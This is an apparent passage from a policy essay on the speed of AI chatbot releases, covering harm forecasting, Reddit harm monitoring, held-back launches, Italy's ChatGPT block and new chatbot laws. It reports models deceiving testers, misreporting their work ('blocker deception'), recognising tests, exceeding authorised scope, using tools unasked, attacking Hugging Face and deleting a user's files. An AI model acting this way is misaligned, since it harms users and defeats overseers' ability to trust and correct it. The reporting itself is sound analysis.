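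OpenAI says it could not expect to measure behaviour less common than one in 200,000 messages. A fault just below that limit could still affect almost 6,000 of 1.2 billion weekly conversations. Red teamers therefore still have to search for severe failures directly. Williams and colleagues suggest that later versions of the method could replay more of the conversations likely to go wrong, then adjust the estimate to account for that selection.

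OpenAI also chose the categories, wrote the graders and checked its own forecasts. Registering the forecasts publicly makes selective reporting harder, but outsiders cannot repeat the measurements without access to the private conversations.

A forecast does not stop a launch by itself. OpenAI tried an early version of the method before releasing GPT‑5.4, mainly to check that nothing had become much worse. In the system card, OpenAI said it would have investigated a larger deterioration, but it gave no rate at which it would have held the model back. It estimated that about 47 in 100,000 replies would break the harassment rules and expected the real rate to be lower because other safeguards would help. Williams and colleagues later measured 63 in 100,000, though they may have graded the replies somewhat differently.

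### Public conversations for outside testers

Outsiders can try a weaker version of the method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built it by offering people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share their chats. The conversations took place in 2023 and 2024 with GPT‑3.5 and GPT‑4.

Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT‑5.1, GPT‑5.2 and GPT‑5.4 each rewrite the last reply. Estimates from these rewrites were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's recent private conversations. Using the rewrites to predict which of two models would misbehave less gave the right answer in 63.9% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. In a companion post, OpenAI reports that accuracy fell most for technical faults and for tasks in which the model acts on its own, which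 people rarely gave chatbots in 2023.

Outside testers also usually can't see a model's full reasoning, which helps a grader detect deception. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

A regulator or university could use the same 100,000 conversations to compare chatbots from several companies, and repeat the test whenever a company changed its model. This would help with updates like those to GPT‑4o, about which OpenAI published little at the time. With early access, outsiders could run the test before a launch.

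The accuracy figures apply only to OpenAI's models, however, and WildChat consists of people talking to older versions of ChatGPT, so it may not predict Grok's or Gemini's behaviour equally well. A sample of 100,000 also gives a 95% chance of catching a fault only if it is more common than about one in 33,000. Because the data is public, a company could train its model to do well on it.

### Harm reports from Reddit

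Some harms become visible only when people describe them. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, October 2026), a paper by a team from Google and the University of Edinburgh, presents a way to collect such descriptions from Reddit, a network of discussion forums. The team used a Google model to sort 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The model picked out about 575,000 that seemed to describe a harm or serious worry involving AI.

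The model then summarised each post, extracted short phrases for the problems in it and merged similar ones. It used the most common phrases to build a list of 12 broad harms, most with four subtypes, and assigned each post to one or more harms. The researchers did not give the model an existing list of harms. The computing cost about $3,500, so a regulator or a small research group could afford to repeat the analysis.

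The filter made many mistakes. In a check of 100 posts, 15 of the 50 it had accepted were not about AI harms, and one of the 50 it had rejected should have been accepted. If those rates hold for the whole collection, roughly 170,000 of the accepted posts are irrelevant, and about 100,000 relevant posts are missing. The estimate of missing posts is very uncertain because it is based on a single post. Almost half of the accepted posts also mention general frustration, which is often a complaint about a product rather than a serious harm.

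The collection still contains harms missing from expert lists. About 8,500 posts describe grief over losing an AI companion. These posts surged in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT‑4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired the model. Other posts describe programs that acted without permission, including one that deleted a user's home directory. Some people reported being targeted with "revenge porn" after a popular AI tool added a feature for removing clothes from people in photographs.

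Rowe and colleagues say their method can shorten the time it takes to detect harms "from months to days" compared with incident databases and expert reviews. They did not measure whether it detects harms faster than the companies themselves do. They analysed the posts afterwards, with a model from August 2026, so they didn't catch any of these problems as they happened.

In August 2025, Altman promised to bring back GPT‑4o the day after OpenAI removed it, before a weekly count of posts could have shown a surge. Monitoring is more likely to find a problem before the company does when complaints reach people who don't understand them, as happened on Microsoft's support forum in India. Rowe and colleagues point out that their method also works on support tickets and customer feedback, which reach the company first.

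Reddit is a poor place to look for some of the worst harms. People who have died cannot post. Someone whom a chatbot has convinced of a delusion will probably not report it as a fault, and neither will a patient who never learns that the medical advice was wrong. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated.

How the researchers chose forums may also exaggerate the growth in complaints. They picked the 1,000 forums with the highest share of posts about AI harms in May and June 2026, then went back through 18 months of posts. Forums where people complained a lot in early 2025 but later stopped were less likely to be included.

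Counting unhappy posts without asking what caused them would be a less reliable way to detect harm. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) compared opinions before and after new models came out, using 668,000 Reddit posts about chatbots up to December 2025. It found a backlash against GPT‑5 and a recovery with GPT‑5.1. But GPT‑5 was less sycophantic than the model it replaced, so some users were complaining about a change that made it safer. A company that responded only to users' opinions would have had a reason to make the model more sycophantic again.

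Once users report a new kind of harm, staff can write a grader to look for it in the next replay, when a new model answers old conversations. They could do this for programs that act without permission, but not for grief over a retired model, because the company causes that harm by withdrawing the model, and it wouldn't appear in any reply.

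## Releases held back by companies and rules set by governments

A forecast or a failed test prevents harm only if someone then holds the product back. Companies have occasionally chosen to do this, but governments have rarely forced them to. Most new laws cover what a company does once people are using its product.

### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT‑2, a language model that could continue a passage so fluently that readers might think a person wrote it. OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it first published only a small version, with about a twelfth of the full model's parameters. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

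The delay cost OpenAI little money, because it was not selling GPT‑2. But it kept the full model from most researchers for nearly nine months, and some of them accused the company of exaggerating the danger for publicity. In August 2019 two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of about the same size, so the delay was effective for only six months. During the delay, outside researchers studied how people might misuse GPT‑2 and how to detect its writing.

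OpenAI had a better reason to delay releasing GPT‑2 than a company usually has to delay a chatbot. Once GPT‑2 was released, anyone could download it and run it on their own computer, so OpenAI could not have withdrawn it after a mistake. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can restore the previous version within a day or so.

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. It kept the model for safety research and did not launch it until March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, analyses this decision as a "costly signal", meaning a statement or action for which the sender loses something if it fails to follow through. A company that only claims to care about safety is unlikely to give up customers to prove it.

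CSET distinguishes four kinds of cost that a government or company can take on. "Tying hands" means making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. "Sunk costs" are paid at the outset, for example by building test facilities. "Installment costs" are commitments to pay in future, as with continued checks on its systems. "Reducible costs" are paid up front but may later be earned back, as with a model whose workings are easier to understand. The researchers counted Claude's delay as an installment cost and argued that Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to provoke.

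Anthropic lost public recognition by delaying the release of its chatbot, since ChatGPT became the name that most people knew. It explained the decision publicly only in March 2023, too late to influence OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT. The delay may have postponed the race between chatbot companies by some months, but it could not stop another company from starting one.

In April 2026 Anthropic held back another model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how the company published a 244-page system card for a model it did not intend to release to the public. Anthropic gave selected partners access so they could strengthen their defences first.

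Anthropic has also loosened its own rules. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said Anthropic's safety policy had always paid too much attention to possible catastrophes and too little to present harms such as ordinary chatbot errors. The two Claude delays fit her description, because Anthropic was worried about a race in 2022 and cyberattacks in 2026, and neither delay was meant to prevent errors such as invented court cases.

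### A commercial launch that tests stopped

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT‑6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October. Astra is an *agentic* model, meaning it carries out long tasks with software as well as answering questions. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model had behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the task the user had authorised, without checking back. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* adds that the model used outside tools without asking.

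Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point, but that it had improved in other ways, including a weaker tendency to avoid work. These results may be connected, because a model trained to finish its tasks may also be more likely to exceed its permissions. The press reports gave no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how far Astra fell short.

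This is the clearest public case of OpenAI keeping its May 2025 promise to let deception block a launch, though the company might have decided differently under less pressure. That summer its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI, and Florida had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks.

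OpenAI kept the underlying model for more training. Customers still had GPT‑6 Astra, released only weeks earlier, which OpenAI had promoted as better than GPT‑5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI released GPT‑6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI had used the interval to establish stronger safeguards. It had also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

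The extra weeks seem to have fixed only part of the problem. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT‑6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this fault, which it calls "blocker deception". One of the two reasons for cancelling GPT‑6.1 was how it reported its work to users, and its replacement was still worse at this than GPT‑6 Astra, which was already on sale. The replacement may be much better than GPT‑6.1, but confirming that would require a direct comparison.

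GPT‑6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so its good scores are less reassuring than the same scores from an earlier model. thezvi argues that only matching the earlier model's scores amounts to getting worse, because he expects tests to become more misleading.

As before, rivals did not wait, and Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day of the cancellation. But the delay does not appear to have hurt OpenAI badly. When GPT‑6.2 came out, Bloomberg reported that the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI was in a better position to wait than Google had been in early 2023, partly because it already had a strong model on sale, while Google had no public chatbot.

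### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment information. On 30 March the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI responded by blocking access from the country.

The Garante relied on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and the bug was only one of its concerns. It said OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check users' ages. It also objected that ChatGPT's answers did not always match the facts, which made the company's handling of personal data inaccurate (VelvetMag, 2023). A regulator had therefore treated hallucination as a possible breach of the law within four months of ChatGPT's launch.

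On 11 April the Garante set conditions for lifting the order. The main ones appear in Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023).

| What OpenAI had to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Explain, before people register, how ChatGPT uses personal data | 30 April |
| Ask users in Italy to declare that they are adults | On ChatGPT's return |
| Let people object to the use of their data for training | 30 April |
| Let people have false information about them corrected, or deleted if correction is impossible | 30 April |
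| Run an information campaign in the Italian media | 15 May |
| Submit a plan for verifying ages | 31 May |
| Exclude children under 13, and teenagers without parental consent | 30 September |

ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after about four weeks. ANSA (2023) reported that OpenAI had made more information available and given people easier ways to use their rights. Although the order came from one country, some of these changes applied across Europe, and a few beyond it.

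The changes did little about the harms in the cases so far. People have to discover a false statement about themselves before they can ask OpenAI to correct it, and correcting one does not make the model less likely to produce another. The age check accepted whatever age the user declared. The age verification due by September 2023 would have been much more relevant to the later suicide cases. That deadline was about two years before OpenAI introduced parental controls.

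The block also had a downside for users. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. They found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools to get around internet restrictions. Their later analysis of more programmers found mixed effects, with less experienced programmers producing more during the ban. The economic damage was therefore probably brief, and the protection was incomplete.

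### The fine and the appeal

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT's return. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 breach, had no system for verifying users' ages and had not carried out the earlier campaign. OpenAI appealed and, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, called the decision "disproportionate".

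On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had the authority to make it. Under the GDPR, a company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the regulator in the country where it has its European base. OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT, so any national regulator could act. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the breach. Ireland's regulator formally recognised the subsidiary on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante began penalty proceedings.

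The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date. The judge rejected this distinction and held that the Garante had started the proceedings lawfully but should have passed them to Ireland, because it had not yet made a final decision. Otherwise a court would have to examine the alleged violations to decide which regulator had jurisdiction.

The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the questions. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the annulled fine as the only final GDPR enforcement action on generative AI that any European authority had adopted.

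The temporary order achieved far more than the fine. OpenAI made changes in four weeks to restore its service in Italy, whereas no fine was in force three years after the breach. National regulators can still take urgent measures under the GDPR when people's rights need immediate protection, even if the company is based elsewhere. They may therefore still be able to issue orders like the Garante's of March 2023.

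### What the newer laws require

American states have concentrated on chatbots used for companionship. According to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislative commission JCOTS, more than 30 states introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 had passed laws by the end of July. Ten of the bills that passed had provisions for minors. That focus is partly due to a White House order that discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety.

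The table compares four laws that differ in what they require and which harms they cover.

| Law | Timing | Main requirement | Harms covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Safeguards in use, with annual reports from July 2027 | Suicide and self-harm; sexual content for minors |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | A published safety plan and reports of serious incidents | Catastrophic risks |
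| Illinois, SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Audits | Mainly catastrophic risks |
| EU, rules on general-purpose models | Commission can enforce them since August 2026 | Testing and risk reduction for the most powerful models, with incident reports | "Systemic" risks, mainly catastrophic in practice |

California's law fits the cases of Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer most closely. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Their operators must have a procedure to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and refer users to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable steps to prevent sexual content and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. People harmed by a violation can sue.

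The law's effect will depend on how well companies carry it out. OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly told Adam Raine to seek help, so requiring referrals might have changed little for him, while preventing it from discussing suicide methods could have changed much more. The rules for minors apply only if a company knows the user's age, which gives companies a reason not to find out. The law also does not require companies to test chatbots before release, though a company could hardly know whether its procedure worked without trying it.

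JCOTS concluded that distinguishing companion chatbots from general assistants makes little sense for policy, because people turn to both for emotional support and the same features can cause harm in either. OpenAI might rely on that distinction by arguing that ChatGPT is a general assistant.

New York's RAISE Act concerns a different danger, events such as mass deaths or at least a billion dollars of damage. It requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish and follow a plan for managing such risks, and to report serious safety incidents, generally within 72 hours. It would not have required OpenAI to test its April 2025 update for flattery.

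Outsiders can't see whether a company follows its published plan, and the audits under Illinois's SB 315 address this problem. But an auditor who checks a company against its own plan will notice a missing test for sycophancy only if the plan requires one, and in April 2025 OpenAI's plan didn't require one.

Of the four, the EU's rules come closest to requiring tests before release, though a company doesn't need the European Commission's permission to launch a model. Companies with the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and reduce systemic risks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

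The law's definition of systemic risk covers serious effects on public health, but the voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show compliance focuses on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. The Commission could argue that a chatbot poses a systemic risk if it encourages delusions in a small share of hundreds of millions of users, but it would be harder to argue this about a false legal citation.

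None of these laws limits how often a chatbot may state falsehoods. For everyday harms, the EU's separate ban on sexual images made without consent gives companies a stronger legal reason to test before launch.

### The case against testing rules

Opponents of mandatory testing point out that a delay can prolong harm as well as prevent it. GPT‑5 was less sycophantic than GPT‑4o, for example, so requiring three months of testing before its release would have kept people on GPT‑4o for longer.

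An invented example shows when testing is worth the delay. Suppose the current version of a chatbot harms 120,000 users a week. A good update would halve that number, and a bad one would add 60,000. If the law requires two weeks of testing, each good update arrives two weeks late, and 120,000 cases of harm occur that it would have prevented.

| How long a bad update would stay in use without the test | Extra cases it would cause | Bad updates the test must catch for each good one it delays |
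|---|---|---|
| 5 days | About 43,000 | About 3 |
| 17 weeks | About 1 million | About 1 in 8 |

A two-week test is hard to justify if users would expose a bad update within days, as they did with the April 2025 version of GPT‑4o. It is much easier to justify for a fault that people don't notice, such as growing dependence on a chatbot. The case for testing also depends on whether the test looks for the right fault.

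A law could let companies skip the wait when they restore an old version or fix a dangerous fault. They would then be tempted to describe ordinary updates as safety fixes, so a regulator would have to check some of those claims afterwards.

Testing also takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $2 million audit would cost 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% for one that earns $10 million. A large company might welcome a rule that its smaller competitors could not afford to follow. New York avoids this by applying its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

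A revenue threshold could exempt small companies that can still do serious harm. Character.AI was a start-up when Sewell Setzer began using it, and a threshold of this kind would almost certainly have exempted it. Lawmakers could instead base the duty on the number of users or on whether a product admits children. Useful tests can also be cheap. A start-up could simulate a few hundred conversations with a distressed teenager, paying for little more than computing and a clinician's time to read them.

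A further objection is that lawmakers don't yet know which rules work. JCOTS accepts that there is little population-level evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm. It still recommends legislation, because companies hold much of the information that researchers would need to show a causal link. It proposes making companies more open and reviewing the laws once they are in force.

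JCOTS also cites the history of social media, where it judges that voluntary commitments were largely ineffective. Chatbot companies have a more mixed record. OpenAI canceled GPT‑6.1 Astra, but Google published a promised safety report late and Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause. A legal duty would at least apply to all of them, so a company that took time to test would not lose customers to a rival that skipped the same test.

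## What the cases show about release speed

The table compares eleven of the failures. It measures the time to a fix from the day the faulty version reached the public, and uses "unknown" where the public evidence is not enough to determine the answer.

| Failure | Testing before launch | Did the company know? | Who exposed it | First fix | Lasting fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's invented facts, 2022 | Unknown | Yes, it warned users | Users and opposing lawyers | No single fix | None |
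| Character.AI and minors, 2022 | Unknown | Unknown | A bereaved mother | 23 months | 38 months |
| Bing's hostile replies, 2023 | Unknown for the launched model | Users in India had complained | Users and journalists | 10 days | 114 days |
| Bard's dangerous advice, 2023 | Unknown | Yes | Employees, through the press | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta's romantic chatbots, 2024 | Unknown | Yes | Reuters | About 18 months | About 2 years |
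| AI Overviews' absurd answers, 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Users | About 14 days | Incomplete in 2026 |
| GPT‑4o and users in crisis, 2024 | One week for catastrophic risks, otherwise unknown | Disputed | Bereaved families | Up to 18 months | Unknown |
| GPT‑4o's flattering update, 2025 | Unknown | Testers had doubts | Users | 3 days | 5 days for the rollback, 105 for a less flattering default |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, 2025 | Unknown | It had seen a similar failure | Users | 16 hours | Unknown |
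| Grok's sexualised images, 2025 | Unknown | The abuse was common elsewhere | Users | About 2 weeks | Unknown |
| ChatGPT Health's missing crisis banner, 2026 | Two years of doctors' feedback | Unknown | Researchers | Unknown | Unknown |

The testing column has only two figures. OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT Health covers doctors' feedback on several models. The other, a week of tests for GPT‑4o, came from anonymous employees and concerns different dangers. So people who blame one of these failures on haste usually infer the haste from other evidence, such as a rival's launch date.

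Fixes took anywhere from 16 hours to more than three years, and technical difficulty doesn't explain the difference. Character.AI could have changed its age rating in an afternoon, but took 23 months. xAI stopped Grok's antisemitic posts, which everyone on X could read, in less than a day. Companies mostly acted faster when the public could see the fault than when the harm took place in private conversations.

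### When more time would have prevented harm

More time before a launch prevents harm only under three conditions. Staff must have a test that can reveal the fault, or be able to build one. Someone must use the time to run it. And a bad result must stop the launch, or at least change what the company launches.

Because all three have to hold, their chances multiply. Suppose, in an invented example, that there is a 90% chance that a suitable test is possible, a 30% chance that someone then runs it, and a 50% chance that a bad result stops the launch. The company would then prevent the harm 13.5% of the time. If an extra month raised the chance of running the test to 50%, the figure would rise to 22.5%. A rule that a bad result always stops the launch would raise it to 27% without the extra month. Both changes together would raise it to 45%.

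The next table sorts the failures by what seems to have been missing.

| What was missing | Failures |
|---|---|
| A practical test before launch | Minors' dependence on Character.AI |
| Someone to run the test | Bing, AI Overviews, GPT‑4o and users in crisis, both Grok failures, ChatGPT Health |
| A result that could stop the launch | ChatGPT's invented facts, Bard, GPT‑4o's flattering update, Meta's chatbots |

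Character.AI is the only case where the main obstacle to catching the harm before release was the lack of a practical test. Dependence on a companion chatbot takes months to develop, which makes it hard to test for. Even so, the company could have studied adults first.

In the six cases where nobody seems to have run the right test, that test would usually have taken days at most. For example, xAI could have tried Grok's new instructions on real hateful threads. The companies needed someone to think of such tests more than they needed another month. Haste may still have contributed, because people rushing to meet a deadline have little time to consider what else could go wrong. But extra time would have helped xAI little if it had only two or three people to use it. Some useful tests take longer, as the Oxford medical trial did.

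In the four cases where a test result could not stop the launch, more testing would mostly have confirmed what people inside the company already knew or suspected. Google's staff had described Bard's dangerous advice, and OpenAI's testers had noticed that the flattering update felt wrong. Meta's written standards allowed romantic conversations with children, so a tester applying those standards would have passed a chatbot that held such conversations.

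Several of these placements could change as more evidence comes out. If OpenAI's safety board knew about Bing's behaviour in India, as Daniel Kokotajlo says, Bing belongs with the failures that people knew about. GPT‑4o would belong there too if the families can prove that OpenAI ignored internal warnings. And if xAI wanted Grok's image editor to have loose limits, a test showing that it undressed strangers might not have delayed the launch.

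OpenAI's cancelled GPT‑6.1 Astra met all three conditions. Staff had tests for deception and ran them, and the company acted on the results. The delay did not remove the fault completely, but it kept a model that had failed the tests away from customers.

The best evidence that time itself matters comes from GPT‑4, whose testers reportedly found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) states that the company spent more than six months making the model safer after training, before releasing it publicly. It also reports that GPT‑4 was 82% less likely than GPT‑3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content. That figure compares two different models, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the six months. Bing's users did not get the full benefit of this work, because Microsoft gave them an early version of GPT‑4 before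 OpenAI released the model.

### The argument for releasing early

OpenAI has long argued that releasing a model is part of making it safe. It wrote in 2023 that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because staff cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse a product. Real use gives them evidence about misuse instead of theories. If the model runs on the company's own servers, staff can also watch for misuse and respond to it. People also need time to get used to AI systems, and trying them helps.

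In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it used to expect one sudden leap to artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people at all mental tasks. If progress worked that way, developers would have to practice for the leap by treating each earlier system with exaggerated caution, and OpenAI gives this as its reason for holding back GPT‑2. It now expects gradual improvements, with developers learning from each system how to make the next one safer, and therefore argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

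The case for learning from public releases depends largely on whether lessons from one model apply to the next. OpenAI cautions that insights from earlier models are useful but not definitive. It also depends on mistakes being small enough to learn from, and the users harmed by a mistake may not be the ones who benefit from the lesson.

The April 2025 update to GPT‑4o supports OpenAI's claim about laboratories. OpenAI's offline tests and A/B test had looked good, but the public noticed the flattery within two days. Google also learned about the rocks answer from users. OpenAI could point to hallucination too. It wrote in 2023 that answers users had flagged as wrong were a main source of data for improving GPT‑4's accuracy. By OpenAI's own measure, GPT‑4 was 40% more likely than GPT‑3.5 to produce factual content.

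But two years later, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped train GPT‑4o to flatter them. Companies can therefore use feedback to find errors that users recognise, but it is a poor guide to flattery or dependence.

Companies also have to act on what users report, and Microsoft did not do so in time with Bing, nor did OpenAI with the flattering update. In its 2023 statement, OpenAI called protecting children a critical focus and said it was "looking into verification options" for users' ages. It introduced parental controls about two and a half years later, after Adam Raine's parents had sued.

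The claim that society adapts has mixed support. Judges have learned to look for invented cases, but American courts dealt with far more lawyers' filings containing them in 2025 than in 2023. One reason may be that people cannot easily tell when to trust a chatbot. Stanford Law School's *The Cardboard Cockpit and the Apprentice’s Broom*, a commentary on hurried releases, argues that an untested chatbot sounds just as fluent as a tested one. It gives the example of Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association introduced in 2023 in place of its helpline staff. Within days Tessa was giving weight-loss tips to people with eating disorders, and the association shut it down.

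Frequent updates make it even harder for users to adapt. A user who has learned where one version goes wrong may be using a different one a month later, and OpenAI did not announce in advance the update that made its chatbot more flattering.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that *How we think about safety and alignment* subtly pushes the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). In that post, OpenAI does say it might limit a model to trusted users or controlled settings if the risks became unacceptable. But Brundage's worry fits what happened about seven weeks after the post, when OpenAI released the flattering update because its ratings were good and the only evidence against it was its testers' impression.

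OpenAI may be right about learning from real use, but that doesn't require releasing a model to everyone at once. In 2023 OpenAI said that it released new systems to "a steadily broadening group of people". Yet it had opened ChatGPT to the whole public on one day, and in 2025 it gave the flattering update to all users within two days. Even if a serious fault affects only one user in 100,000, a release to 1% of ChatGPT's users would produce enough cases to investigate. Releasing the model to the other 99% would harm many more people and teach the company little more.

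A slower rollout could have limited both Grok failures. It would have helped with the flattering update only if staff had also read users' comments.

The other obstacle is that a company that widens access slowly may lose users to one that doesn't, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. OpenAI acknowledged this in 2023, when it called for global governance "so no one cuts corners to get ahead".

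### What drug approvals show about deadlines

Nobody has measured how the speed of chatbot releases affects harm, but researchers have studied a similar question about medicines. A 1992 law led the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to adopt target times for its decisions on new drugs, about ten months for an ordinary application and six for a priority one. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before the target date were more likely to leave the market for safety reasons or to need new warnings than drugs it approved earlier or later.

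Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) later reported the same pattern and found that approvals cluster just before the deadline. But the FDA does not choose at random which drugs to approve near the deadline. Difficult applications may take longer to review and also involve riskier drugs, in which case the deadline would not be the cause of the added risk.

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied drug approvals around the end of the calendar year, a deadline that no law imposes. In their data, regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea issued 18.6% of their approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months. Among drugs for the same disease approved in the same year, those approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects in both the United States and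 the EU.

A busier December seemed to make this worse. When December's share of the year's approvals was 9 percentage points higher, each December drug had about 10% more adverse reports in the United States. Cohen and colleagues found that the December drugs were no more novel than the others, which suggests that regulators were not saving unusual drugs for the end of the year. They also found no sign that companies timed their applications to get a lenient review.

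One weakness in the evidence is that adverse reports depend partly on how many people take a drug and how many report problems, although the American result held after a correction for market size. With the strictest controls, the American estimate was only weakly significant, while the European one was much firmer. Cohen and colleagues estimated that hurried reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but called this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They could not count the patients who benefited from getting drugs sooner, so they left open whether the rush did more harm than good.

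Other studies disagree about the FDA's formal deadline. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, described an analysis of more than 200 drugs. Of these, 11 were later withdrawn and 30 received a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind. How close a drug's approval was to the target date did not help predict either outcome, but with so few withdrawals, the researchers could easily have missed a real effect.

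*Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reported on a study of 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. About 32% were withdrawn or received a new boxed warning or another safety notice during a typical follow-up of nearly 12 years. Drugs approved near the FDA's review deadline had more of these events. But *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals* (KFF Health News) noted that drugs approved in under 200 days had fewer, perhaps because some applications contained clearer evidence of safety.

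These results suggest that a quick decision can be safe when the evidence is clear, and that the danger comes from having to meet a deadline. This resembles the complaint about GPT‑4o in 2024, when OpenAI had invited staff to the launch party before the safety tests began. Cohen and colleagues also suggest that regulators in a hurry approve drugs rather than reject them because an approval is visible immediately, while side effects may take years to appear. A chatbot company has a similar reason to launch on time.

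The comparison has an important limit because an FDA deadline shortens only the agency's review. By then, companies have usually spent five to ten years testing a drug on people, and about 90% of drugs that enter those trials never reach approval. The studies therefore measure the effects of hurried judgment and provide little evidence about the effects of short testing. They are most relevant to launches where a company had a warning and had to decide what to do about it.

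Cohen and colleagues propose a "holding tank", in which regulators would recheck drugs they had approved in a busy period before letting them go on sale. A chatbot company could similarly ask people who did not work on a launch to review the testers' doubts a few days after the decision to launch.

### What Firefox shows about frequent releases

Software companies have more experience with frequent updates. In March 2011 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, went from releasing a major version about once a year to releasing one every six weeks. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, by Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, compared versions from before and after the change, using crash and bug reports from 2010 and 2011.

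| Measure | Slow releases | Fast releases |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time to fix a bug | 16 days | 6 days |
| Share of bugs fixed during testing | Higher | Lower |
| Bugs reported after release, per day | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Running time before a crash | Longer | Shorter |

Faster Firefox releases did not produce noticeably more bugs. Mozilla repaired the typical bug almost three times as fast, but it fixed a smaller share of bugs before release. Khomh and colleagues suggest that developers received too many reports at once to sort through them in time. In August 2011, Firefox had about 2,600 bug reports that nobody had touched for five months.

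The shorter repair time may partly reflect which bugs were fixed, not how fast developers worked. In *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality* (2015), a longer version of the study, Khomh and colleagues found that developers postponed harder bugs to later versions. Suppose five bugs take 4 days each to fix and five take 30. The median is 17 days. If developers postpone the five harder bugs, the median for the bugs they have fixed falls to 4 days, even though nobody is working faster.

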